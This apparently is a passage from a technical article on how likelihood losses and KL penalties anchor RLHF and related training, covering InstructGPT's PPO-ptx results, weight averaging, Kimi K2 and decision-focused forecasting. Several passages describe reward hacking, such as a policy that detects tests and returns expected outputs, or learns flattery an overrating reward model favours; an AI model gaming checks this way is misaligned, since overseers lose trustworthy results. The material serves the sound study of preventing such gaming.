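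Yang, Ge and colleagues then added the signal-to-distortion ratio as a further loss against the clean recordings. The ratio went back up to 18.6 decibels, as expected in a model trained on it. The word error rate was not a training target, so its fall to 2.7 per cent is better evidence that the speech had improved. The reference loss therefore has to put enough weight on the particular distortion that the metric does not penalise. The researchers report only one PESQ weight for each version of the model, so a smaller weight might have worked just as well as the extra loss.

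### Image generators

Recent work on image generators also trains on automatic scores, but often uses a KL penalty instead of a reference loss as the anchor. *GARDO* (2025) reports that penalising the roughly 10 per cent of generated images with the most uncertain rewards was enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), an adaptive KL penalty kept rewards high and led to fewer images with blank white backgrounds. In *iADD* (2026), however, a version with a KL penalty resisted reward hacking better but did not match the paper's own method, which has no such penalty, on reward and diversity. These results are therefore limited evidence about training on a fixed set of images.

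### What human judges confirmed

Only Paulus and colleagues had raters compare outputs trained on the reward with and without a likelihood term, and the raters confirmed that the term kept sentences readable. Google's raters found the refined translations about as good as the earlier ones, but they had no translations trained on the reward alone for comparison. In speech, listeners confirmed that training on PESQ alone does harm. The evidence that a clean-speech loss repairs this harm comes from other automatic metrics, which a network might also learn to exploit if engineers trained on them.

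## Keeping pretrained abilities during RLHF: the InstructGPT experiments

Paulus and colleagues computed their likelihood loss on human summaries of the same kind of articles that the policy was rewarded for summarizing. In InstructGPT, OpenAI computed it on general pretraining text that was not matched to the reinforcement-learning prompts. OpenAI did this to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from such text.

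OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in three sizes with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. RLHF made the models much better at following customers' instructions but worse at reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of drop in performance an "alignment tax". OpenAI's post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), explains that developers are less likely to adopt an alignment method if it makes models worse at tasks people care about. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same term for the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus its score after safety training.

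### The objective

The PPO-ptx objective has three terms:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy π's answer, and z is a passage of pretraining text. The first average is over prompts and answers, and the second is over passages.

The reward r(x, y) comes from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which the researchers fitted to contractors' rankings of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The difference between two answers' rewards is the predicted log odds that a contractor prefers the first answer to the second. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that a contractor will prefer it about 73 per cent of the time.

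The term with β is the KL penalty. π_SFT is a frozen copy of the model that reinforcement learning started from, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. With β at 0.02, an answer loses one point of reward for every 50 nats by which its log-probability under the policy exceeds its log-probability under the frozen model. A 100-token answer reaches 50 nats if the policy makes each token about 1.65 times as probable as the frozen model does. The policy can therefore move quite far from the frozen model if the reward model gives the result a high score.

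The last term is the reference loss with its sign reversed. Its weight γ, which earlier examples called λ, is 27.8 here. The researchers drew the passages at random from GPT-3's training data and used eight for each answer the policy generated, or about two million over the run.

Setting γ to zero gives the comparison model, which Ouyang and colleagues call PPO. Both versions started from GPT-3 models that had been trained on the demonstrations for two passes, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in. The PPO version was therefore also trained on some pretraining text, but only before reinforcement learning began. Comparing the two versions measures the effect of adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the versions it offered to customers on the same human feedback, but by a similar rather than identical method.

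### What the pretraining text recovered

The researchers tested the models on public datasets. In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a passage, or reports that the passage does not contain the answer. DROP requires some reasoning about the passage, such as working out which age group in a town is the second largest. Both use F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The translation test uses BLEU. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text from four options.

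A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples before the actual question, while a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question. These are the results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
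| HellaSwag (% correct) | few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

With few-shot prompts, mixing in pretraining text reversed the whole performance decline on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the declines on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx did better than GPT-3.

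The zero-shot results are less encouraging. On DROP, the PPO model lost 14.5 points and the pretraining text recovered only 2.2 of them. In the smaller models, it recovered nothing on DROP or SQuADv2. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 58.66 on SQuADv2 before RLHF, 47.42 after PPO and 47.23 after PPO-ptx. On DROP, it scored 12.34 after PPO and 10.64 after PPO-ptx. On translation, however, the pretraining text recovered roughly half of the zero-shot loss in both smaller models.

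Part of the drop in zero-shot scores may come from a change in how the model words its answers. If the correct answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44 came second", the answer is right, but only three of its seven words match and the F1 score is 0.6. RLHF trains a model to respond to instructions the way the contractors like, and a zero-shot prompt is an instruction. A few-shot prompt includes solved examples that show the model how short the answer should be, and it looks more like a page of exercises that might appear in the pretraining text.

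Results from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that the researchers trained on the demonstrations alone, without reinforcement learning, also support this reading. It scored 15.79 on zero-shot DROP, so learning from demonstrations was enough to cause most of the decline. With few-shot prompts the same model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3, so it had not lost the ability to reason about a passage. But wordy answers cannot explain the decline on HellaSwag, which the researchers score by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four continuations, so a change of style does not account for all of the alignment tax.

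Adding the pretraining text did not change the contractors' preferences much, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than the PPO models on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest PPO-ptx model's answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions.

These comparisons may mix the effect of the pretraining text with that of the learning rate. The researchers tried several learning rates for each version and kept the models with the best human ratings, so the final PPO and PPO-ptx models may have used different ones. But the differences on SQuADv2 and translation are large, and the experiments on the weights also suggest that the pretraining text has an effect.

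### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

The PPO objective already contained a KL penalty, so the simplest remedy for forgetting would have been to increase its coefficient, β. Ouyang and colleagues compared this with raising γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, by testing the 1.3-billion-parameter model on SQuADv2 and DROP.

Setting γ to 20 or more reversed the drops in score on both tests. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but over some range of values the scores recovered and the reward fell only a little. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value. The researchers chose 27.8, which also worked for the larger models.

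They then set γ to zero and raised β step by step to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty usually held the policy close to a frozen copy that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations and might have lost some abilities itself. The researchers got similar results with the original GPT-3 as the frozen model, so that loss probably doesn't explain the incomplete recovery.

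A better explanation is that the KL penalty, as mentioned earlier, does not directly protect abilities that the reinforcement-learning prompts leave unused. Of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, 45.6 per cent asked for a piece of writing, and only 2.6 per cent asked a question about a supplied text, as SQuADv2 and DROP do. Over 96 per cent of the data were in English. Suppose training barely changes how the policy answers English requests but makes it translate French badly. The KL penalty on English prompts is then close to zero, so even a hundredfold increase in β does little to correct the translations. A reference loss on pretraining text that includes French will rise, because the policy now assigns lower probability to ordinary French sentences.

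The two anchors also treat rare outputs differently, as the example with answers A, B and C showed. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) explains that the kind of KL penalty used in RLHF tends to concentrate a policy on outputs that are already probable under the frozen model. KL in the opposite direction, which a likelihood loss on fixed text resembles, encourages the policy to keep assigning probability to all of the frozen model's outputs.

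Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data are critical for keeping pretrained abilities. Their experiment supports this for two reading tests on their smallest model, within the range of β they tried. An extremely large β would leave the policy almost unable to change, which would presumably prevent forgetting but also keep the policy from learning.

### Why the likelihood term could not replace the KL penalty

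The researchers also varied β while keeping the pretraining text in training, and had contractors rate the answers. Ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02. They were poor at 2 and at zero, where the likelihood term was the only anchor.

At β = 2, the policy loses a point of reward for every half nat by which it makes an answer more probable, so it can learn very little from the reward model. The poor ratings at β = 0 are more relevant to gaming. The likely cause is over-optimisation, which Ouyang and colleagues had included the KL penalty to limit. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective directly discourages strange answers that the reward model overrates. The likelihood term never scores those answers, so a policy can predict web pages as well as GPT-3 and still answer a customer's question badly.

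A large model can treat customer requests and ordinary passages differently. If a reward model overrates answers that begin with flattery, the policy can learn to flatter in response to requests and continue ordinary passages exactly as before. Its answers then get worse while its reference loss stays the same. The likelihood term may restrain the policy a little, because both behaviours depend on the same parameters, but the ratings at β = 0 suggest that this was not enough.

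In the summarisation experiment, by contrast, the likelihood loss alone made the summaries readable again. Its reference data were human summaries, which were good outputs for the same kind of input the model was rewarded on, whereas InstructGPT's pretraining passages contained few, if any, good answers to customers' prompts. The same kind of loss can therefore guard against gaming in one system but only against forgetting in another. Later developers sometimes use different data for this loss. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, computes it on demonstrations because the original pretraining data are unavailable.

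### The amount of pretraining text and the length of training

The likelihood term worked only if each update used enough text. The researchers kept γ constant and varied the number of pretraining passages per answer. With four passages, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so the policy was still forgetting. In preliminary experiments, 32 passages gave better human ratings but made training several times slower. The researchers chose eight as a compromise, which doubled training time compared with PPO alone.

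Using more passages makes the estimate of the reference loss's gradient less noisy. Going from four to eight halves the variance, and going from eight to 32 divides it by four. This noise can lower a model's quality by itself, as in the earlier one-parameter example. More passages do not strengthen the reference loss's average pull, because γ multiplies an average over the passages.

The pretraining text also made training more stable and the results less dependent on the learning rate. Without it, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. This is evidence for the stabilising effect that Google's engineers wanted from their own likelihood term.

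The protection weakened with longer training. The researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as long as usual, using three random seeds. On SQuADv2 and DROP, the model started above GPT-3's scores and ended slightly below them. The reference loss is averaged over all kinds of text, and presumably only a small part of that text is passages followed by questions and answers. The policy can get slightly worse at these without raising the average much, particularly if it improves on other text. A stable reference loss therefore does not guarantee that every ability is preserved, and engineers who care about a particular ability have to test it separately.

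Training the largest PPO-ptx model still took about one-sixtieth as much computing as pretraining GPT-3 (60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640). One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

### The cost in truthfulness

The pretraining text made the models less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs. One of them asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic judge rated as true when the prompt contained six sample questions and answers:

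| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.297 |
| 6 billion | 0.220 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| 175 billion | 0.284 | 0.755 | 0.712 |

Adding the pretraining text removed all of the gain from RLHF in the smallest model and about 9 per cent of it in the largest. This could mean that a large model has enough capacity to imitate web text in one context and answer truthfully in another, while a small one has to trade one ability against the other.

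The pattern is less consistent with other prompts. The researchers also added an instruction before the sample questions. They instructed the model to research each answer carefully and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The largest PPO model then gave true answers 94.4 per cent of the time and the largest PPO-ptx model 61.0 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for GPT-3. Mixing in pretraining text had therefore removed two thirds of the gain over GPT-3, even in the largest model.

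The answer "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. When given the instruction but not the sample questions, the largest PPO model gave true answers more often than PPO-ptx (0.879 against 0.815), but fewer of its answers were both true and informative (0.382 against 0.494). In that setting, much of the PPO model's score for truthfulness came from declining to answer, and the pretraining text made the model more useful.

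The automatic judge's scores also overstated the gains of the PPO models, as two researchers thanked in Ouyang and colleagues' acknowledgements pointed out. The scores may therefore overstate the gap between PPO and PPO-ptx too. Human raters found smaller improvements over GPT-3, but they confirmed the worst result, that the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. It was the only RLHF model that did not improve.

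#### Restoring the flaws of web text

One interpretation is that the likelihood term restored the flaws of web text along with the abilities. People repeat popular myths online, so a model that predicts online text well has to give those myths a fairly high probability. The reward had the opposite effect, because contractors tended to prefer accurate answers. The likelihood loss doesn't distinguish a myth from a correct translation, since both are text in the reference data. Raising γ to preserve translation ability therefore also increases the pressure on the model to repeat the myths.

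The tests for social bias show the same pull toward GPT-3's behavior more precisely. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's name, and the researchers measured how evenly each model split its probability between the two. A value of 1 means no preference, and lower values mean a stronger one. With no instruction in the prompt, the values from the smallest to the largest model were 0.448, 0.430 and 0.410 for GPT-3, and 0.355, 0.361 and 0.326 for PPO. For PPO-ptx they were 0.448, 0.434 and 0.413, almost the same as GPT-3's.

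In this case, PPO had made the preferences stronger, which counts as harmful on the test, and the likelihood term undid that change. Ouyang and colleagues note that instruction-trained models seem more certain of their outputs whether or not those outputs are stereotyped. The likelihood term brings back the statistics of the pretraining text, and whether this helps depends on what the reward had changed.

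The effect also depended on the prompt. When the sentences followed a request for polite and unbiased text, the largest PPO-ptx model scored 0.243, close to PPO's 0.270 and far from GPT-3's 0.362. The likelihood term restored GPT-3's behaviour on bare sentences, which look like pretraining text, but not after an instruction, where the reward had more influence. The few-shot and zero-shot results for reading comprehension fit this pattern, but the TruthfulQA results fit less well, because the pretraining text lowered truthfulness even when the prompt began with an instruction.

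Evidence on toxic language is weaker. When the largest models completed sentences without any instruction, their average toxicity scores were 0.231 for GPT-3, 0.228 for PPO and 0.234 for PPO-ptx. At the two smaller sizes, PPO-ptx also returned to about GPT-3's level, but the differences are tiny. When the prompt asked for respectful text, the largest PPO-ptx model was slightly less toxic than the largest PPO model (0.196 against 0.205), so it kept the improvement from the reward.

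Ouyang and colleagues warn that their method may make undesirable behaviour more likely on some tasks if the pretraining data contain it. They suggest filtering toxic passages out of that data or adding synthetic instructions to it. Insults are probably easier to filter out than myths, because a false claim about heart attacks can read like sound medical advice.

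## Which later language models kept the reference term, and what replaced it

Anthropic also trained assistants with RLHF in 2022, but without mixing in pretraining text. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports severe losses on standard language tests only in the smaller models. After RLHF, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better than before with zero-shot prompts and about the same with few-shot prompts. RLHF also improved the programming performance of models already fine-tuned on code.

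Bai and colleagues suspect that large models are less prone to forgetting. That cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, still lost almost 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2 when it trained without pretraining text. The two teams also used different tests. Anthropic averaged results from seven, mostly of knowledge and common sense. OpenAI saw its largest losses on translation and SQuADv2, and none of Anthropic's tests involved translation or questions like those in SQuADv2. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, OpenAI's model lost only about 3 points.

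Anthropic also skipped supervised training on human demonstrations. In OpenAI's experiments, that training alone caused most of the zero-shot decline on DROP. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether a large model needs the pretraining term.

### Replaying old text or averaging the weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared the pretraining term with remedies that need less compute. They call the term "experience replay", the usual name for training on stored examples of old tasks. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data are public, on chat conversations and then trained it on Anthropic's preference data.

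Their main RLHF method was rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell too.

To test most of the remedies, the researchers collected the winning answers from a whole run and retrained the starting model on them with the remedy added. For replay, they added random pretraining text and set λ by the amount of text instead of a coefficient. With λ at 4, the model saw four pretraining tokens for every token of winning answers.

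The main rival to replay was weight averaging, which uses no old data at all. Engineers finish RLHF and then blend the model's parameters from before and after it:

θ_average = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

Averaging makes it possible to try many values of α without retraining. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the other remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and training the model to match its old outputs. In separate PPO runs, it did much better than KL penalties with coefficients from 0.05 to 0.2.

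Lin and colleagues attribute replay's poorer results to the size of the pretraining data. Their alignment data contained 400 million tokens, and the largest replay set was four times that, or about 0.13 per cent of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. (They put the share at 0.03 per cent or less, which does not match these counts.) A small share is not a problem in itself, because a random sample contains each kind of text in its usual proportion, but as with InstructGPT, a rare skill barely affects the average loss. A skill that appears in one token in 100,000 would account for only about 16,000 tokens of the largest replay set.

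Averaging did better than replay on two of three kinds of test, but this does not mean that replay failed. The replay runs used a fixed set of winning answers, whereas OpenAI mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning on fresh answers. The model was also small, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that forgetting is worse in small models.

Lin and colleagues then refined averaging by giving the lower, middle and upper layers separate values of α. They applied this to Zephyr-7B-β, a larger chat model. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. Its win rate against a set of GPT-4 answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.10 to 9.32 per cent. These gains are small, but the method required no further training of the chat model itself and no pretraining text.

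Averaging can also undo some over-optimisation. In the earlier one-parameter example, suppose training on the proxy alone has moved θ from 0 to 4, where the true value is −4. An average with α at 0.25 brings θ back to 1, where the true value is at its maximum of 0.5. As with early stopping, engineers could not choose that α from the proxy reward alone. Lin and colleagues mostly used a reward model to measure alignment, so their experiments provide little evidence of how well averaging works against gaming.

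### The likelihood term in Kimi K2

At least one large developer, Moonshot AI, used a likelihood term three years after InstructGPT. It added what it calls a PTX loss to the reinforcement learning of Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters released in July 2025. Moonshot selected the examples for this loss by hand for quality instead of drawing random pretraining text.

Moonshot AI says the loss was meant to stop the model from forgetting valuable data while it trained on many kinds of task at once, and to keep it from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in that training. The company credits the loss with much better generalisation across domains, but gives no figures with that claim.

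Selecting the data by hand avoids a problem that InstructGPT had, because training on well-chosen answers is less likely to teach a model to repeat popular myths. But hand-picked data covers less. A few thousand excellent answers in English and Chinese, for example, would do little to preserve a model's Portuguese.

Moonshot AI dealt with gaming mainly through the reward, and did not list it among the purposes of the loss. For example, it added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, and scoring rules meant to rule out known exploits. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a similar approach for the next model, using several alternative sets of scoring rules so that the policy cannot adapt to the weaknesses of a single one.

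The published reinforcement-learning objective for K2.5 contains no likelihood term on fixed data. This is only weak evidence that Moonshot AI dropped the term, because its formula for K2 also omitted it, even though the company used the term to train K2.

Some preference training without reinforcement learning also uses a likelihood term. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives the example of adding one to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO rewards the policy for making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, which it can do while making both less likely. If the better answer's probability falls from 10 per cent to 5 and the worse one's from 10 to 1, the better answer becomes five times as likely as the worse one but half as likely as before. A likelihood loss on the better answers discourages this drop. Lambert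 describes most such additions, including InstructGPT's pretraining term, as scaffolding that stabilises one setup and that developers remove in the next generation of models.

### Dropping the KL penalty as well

Some developers have also removed the KL penalty that InstructGPT used alongside its pretraining term. Lambert writes that the team behind GLM-5, an open-weight model from 2026, removed it to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI has used no frozen reference model in any version from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. He does not say whether GLM-5 or Kimi K3 was trained with a likelihood term.

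Kimi K2.5 does have a penalty, but it compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch of answers. For each token, the objective subtracts

τ · (log π(token) − log π_previous(token))²

where τ is a fixed weight. Training also ignores the reward gradient on any token whose probability has changed too much since the answer was generated. This limits how far the policy moves in one iteration, but not how far it moves over the whole run. If a token's log-probability falls by 0.1 nats in each of 100 iterations, the token ends up about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. A KL penalty towards a frozen model would respond to the accumulated change, while this one responds only to 0.1 nats at a time.

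Developers want this kind of limit because token probabilities can drift between generation and training when models learn to use tools. A single attempt at a task can take more than 20 turns, and the policy may change before the attempt is finished. The software that generates the attempt also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on it. *Kimi K2.5* reports that ignoring tokens whose probabilities had drifted was essential for stable training on long tasks with tools.

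Lambert's team tested a small KL penalty towards a frozen model while training an agent to work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final recipe. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite in their PPO runs on a learned reward model, where the model collapsed before reaching its best reward if the KL coefficient was below 0.05. It began to refuse prompts or break off mid-sentence.

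The difference may be partly due to the rewards. Lambert argues that developers need less regularisation now because they increasingly use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and these are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model. This argument applies to only part of Kimi K2.5's training, since Moonshot AI still used learned reward models for general-purpose tasks.

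### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Another reason to leave out the pretraining term is that reinforcement learning may cause little forgetting without it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can in a simulator. The reinforcement-learning reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

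For each method, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested old abilities, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. Reinforcement learning left these nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them substantially. The damage was worst when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in old abilities.

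This is not evidence against a reference loss on old material. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but here the data were answers to the new task, so nothing in them protected the old abilities.

#### The nearest policy that succeeds

The researchers' explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and that reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. They studied this in a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, where any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit.

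Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives a probability of 60 per cent to "4", 19 per cent to "8", 1 per cent to "0" and 20 per cent to odd digits. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and reinforces the even ones. If it removes the odd answers and keeps the even ones in the same proportions, "4" rises to 75 per cent and "8" to about 24. This moves the network 0.22 nats by the measure used in a KL penalty. A supervised dataset might instead label every such image "0", which is equally correct, but learning that label moves the network 4.6 nats.

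Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward of 0 or 1, the policy gradient converges to the successful policy with the smallest such KL divergence from the starting point. The best predictor of forgetting in their experiments was the KL divergence in the other direction, which averages log π_start(y) − log π(y) over the original model's answers to the new task's prompts. A curve fitted to this quantity explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96 per cent in the digit experiment, where the size of the weight change explained at most 58 per cent.

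That divergence differs only by a constant from a reference loss on the original model's answers to the new prompts. Engineers could therefore limit the divergence directly by saving a set of those answers before training.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the digit task, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose labels that kept the divergence as small as possible. On the chemistry questions, they tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains the model away from wrong answers. A version that used only the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full method, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own outputs.

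Lambert cites a related result from a navigation task in which directions changed from "north" and "east" to "left" and "right" at test time. Reinforcement learning on the original rule raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8 per cent to 91.8 per cent, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

#### Where reinforcement learning still forgets

InstructGPT also learned from its own outputs, with a KL penalty, and still lost much of its reading comprehension. So did Lin and colleagues' model, which in each round trained on the best of its own answers. This is probably because both used a learned reward model. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a policy that always succeeds cannot increase its reward, so it can stop near its starting point. But a learned reward model can nearly always score some answer a little higher, so the policy keeps changing.

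Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that they did not test the largest models, or methods that train on answers from older versions of the policy. Many developers now use such methods for long tasks with tools, so they cannot assume their models will forget as little as the ones in the study.

### Why less forgetting does not mean less gaming

If reinforcement learning on a task preserves old abilities by itself, engineers have less reason to add a pretraining term. But a policy can stay close to the original model and still game its reward. Suppose a model has to write programs that pass a set of tests. At first it solves 5 per cent of the problems properly, passes another 15 per cent by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected outputs, and fails the rest. Both kinds of passing program earn a reward of 1.

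For a typical problem with these proportions, the policy nearest the original model that always passes keeps the two kinds of program in their original ratio, so it cheats 75 per cent of the time. It is 1.6 nats from the original model, while a policy that always solved the problem properly would be 3.0 nats away. The preference for nearby policies therefore favours cheating here, because cheating was the more common way to pass. A reference loss on general text would barely change the outcome, since the model could cheat and still translate French as well as before. A reference loss on proper solutions to similar problems would at least make proper solutions more likely.

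Anthropic's 2022 study also found over-optimisation, even though it found almost no forgetting in large models. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one to train the policy. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other did, so the policy was partly learning the quirks of its own reward model.

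## Keeping forecasts accurate while training them for decisions

A company wants to order from the cheaper of two suppliers but must choose before it knows their costs, which will turn out to be 10 for A and 11 for B. If it forecasts 10.9 for A and 10.8 for B, the mean squared error is 0.425, but the company orders from B and its regret is 1. If it forecasts 5 for A and 20 for B, the mean squared error is 53, but the regret is zero because the suppliers are ranked correctly.

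Decision-focused learning trains a forecaster on regret, so it favours the forecast of 5 and 20. This is useful when a forecaster cannot be accurate everywhere, because training then prioritises accuracy where it affects decisions. Liu gives the example of a driver choosing between a road that always costs 1 and another whose cost depends on a condition x, such as the weather. The two roads cost the same when x is about 1. A straight line fitted by least squares follows the recorded costs closely, but it predicts equal costs at x = 4, so the driver takes the wrong road whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data worse overall but predicts equal costs at x = 1, which leads to nearly perfect decisions.

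Regret alone does not determine how steep that line should be, since a steeper or flatter line through the same crossing point leads to the same choices. Adding a prediction loss selects the one that fits the data best. In the supplier example, a forecast of 10.4 and 10.6 has no regret and a squared error of 0.16. If the company adds λ times the squared error to the regret, this forecast has a lower combined loss than 5 and 20 for any positive λ. If the forecaster can't produce such a forecast and must choose between the two original ones, the weight λ still matters, because the combined loss is lower for 5 and 20 only if λ is below about 0.019.

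The choice among zero-regret forecasts matters when the decision changes. Suppose a third supplier offers a fixed price of 8. A company that uses the forecast of 5 and 20 still orders from A and pays 10, so its regret is 2. It would take the offer if it used either of the more accurate forecasts.

Engineers compute both losses from the same recorded costs, so regret is an accurate score as long as the cost formula is complete and the decision stays the same. The prediction loss therefore mainly guards against errors from small samples and against changes in the decision.

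### Directed regression

*Directed Regression* (Kao, Van Roy and Yan, 2009) proposed an early way to combine the two aims. It studies linear forecasts that guide decisions with a quadratic cost. In its example, a company pays for banner advertisements aimed at several classes of customer. Reaching u customers in a class brings in revenue of y per customer and costs γu², because the company reaches the cheapest customers first. The company forecasts y and uses the forecast to choose u.

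If the forecast is ŷ, the company reaches ŷ/(2γ) customers, and its regret in that class is (ŷ − y)²/(4γ). With γ at 1, predicting revenue of 12 when it is 10 costs the company 1. With γ at 0.1, the same mistake costs 10, because the company reaches ten times as many customers. Decision training still minimises squared errors here, but it gives more weight to the classes that are cheap to reach.

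The weighting matters because all the classes share one set of coefficients, which keeps the model small but forces a compromise between classes if important features are missing. Suppose a coefficient should be 2 in one class and 4 in another where γ is nine times as high. With equal amounts of data from each, least squares gives 3, while minimising the decision loss gives 2.2.

Directed regression fits both models and then mixes their coefficients:

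r = (1 − s) · r_accuracy + s · r_decision

When s is 0.5, the coefficient in the example is 2.6. The method mixes two finished models instead of two losses, much like the weight averaging that researchers later applied to language models after RLHF. Some weighted sum of the losses would give the same answer when there is one coefficient, but generally not when there are several, because a combined loss can move some coefficients further towards their decision-trained values than others.

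Kao and colleagues choose s by cross-validation. They repeatedly fit both models on part of the data and measure the decision loss on the rest. The average held-out loss is quadratic in s, so the best value is easy to find.

They tested directed regression on synthetic problems with 15 quantities to forecast and 60 relevant features, usually giving the model 50 of them. With 20 training examples, least squares and decision training each had about 20 per cent more excess loss than directed regression. Least squares matched directed regression when there were fewer examples or when the model had all 60 features, and decision training matched it when there were many more examples. Neither method beat directed regression in any of the settings.

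The theory behind the method gives the ideal share under a simplified model:

s = 1 / (1 + σ²_noise / (N · σ²_missing))

N is the number of training examples, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the random noise, and σ_missing measures how strongly the missing features affect the outcome. If σ_noise is 5 and σ_missing is 1, the ideal share is 0.5 with 25 examples and 0.8 with 100. If σ_missing is only 0.2, the ideal share with 25 examples is about 0.04. Least squares gives estimates that are biased for the decision, and decision training removes that bias but makes the estimates vary more from sample to sample. More data reduces the variation but not the bias.

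In practice nobody knows σ_missing, so the company has to rely on cross-validation, which protects against overfitting but not against a cost that the decision loss leaves out.

### When training on accuracy alone leads to better decisions

When no features are missing, directed regression puts all the weight on accuracy. Later statistical work found the same pattern in other kinds of decisions. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) studied how quickly regret shrinks with more data for decisions with linear costs and constraints, when the family of models contains the true one.

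The simplest example can be pictured as trading. Someone sees a signal x between −1 and 1 and must either buy or sell one unit. Buying costs x on average and selling earns x, so the right rule is to buy when x is negative. The forecasting model already has the correct form, x − θ, and only θ, whose true value is zero, must be estimated from noisy past costs.

Least squares estimates θ from the size of every recorded cost, while decision training picks the threshold that would have made the most money on the past signals. Any two thresholds between the same two neighbouring signals would have led to identical trades, so they score the same in decision training. Hu and colleagues simulated this with 32 to 2,048 past observations, repeating each size 500 times. According to the trends they fitted, doubling the data cut regret by about 51 per cent with least squares and about 37 per cent with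 decision training.

The difference appears only if near-ties between decisions are not too common. Without this condition, the guaranteed bounds for both methods shrink at the same slower rate of 1/√n for n examples. Hu and colleagues also found that decision training has advantages for simple, interpretable models, which are almost certainly misspecified, meaning they cannot represent the true relationship.

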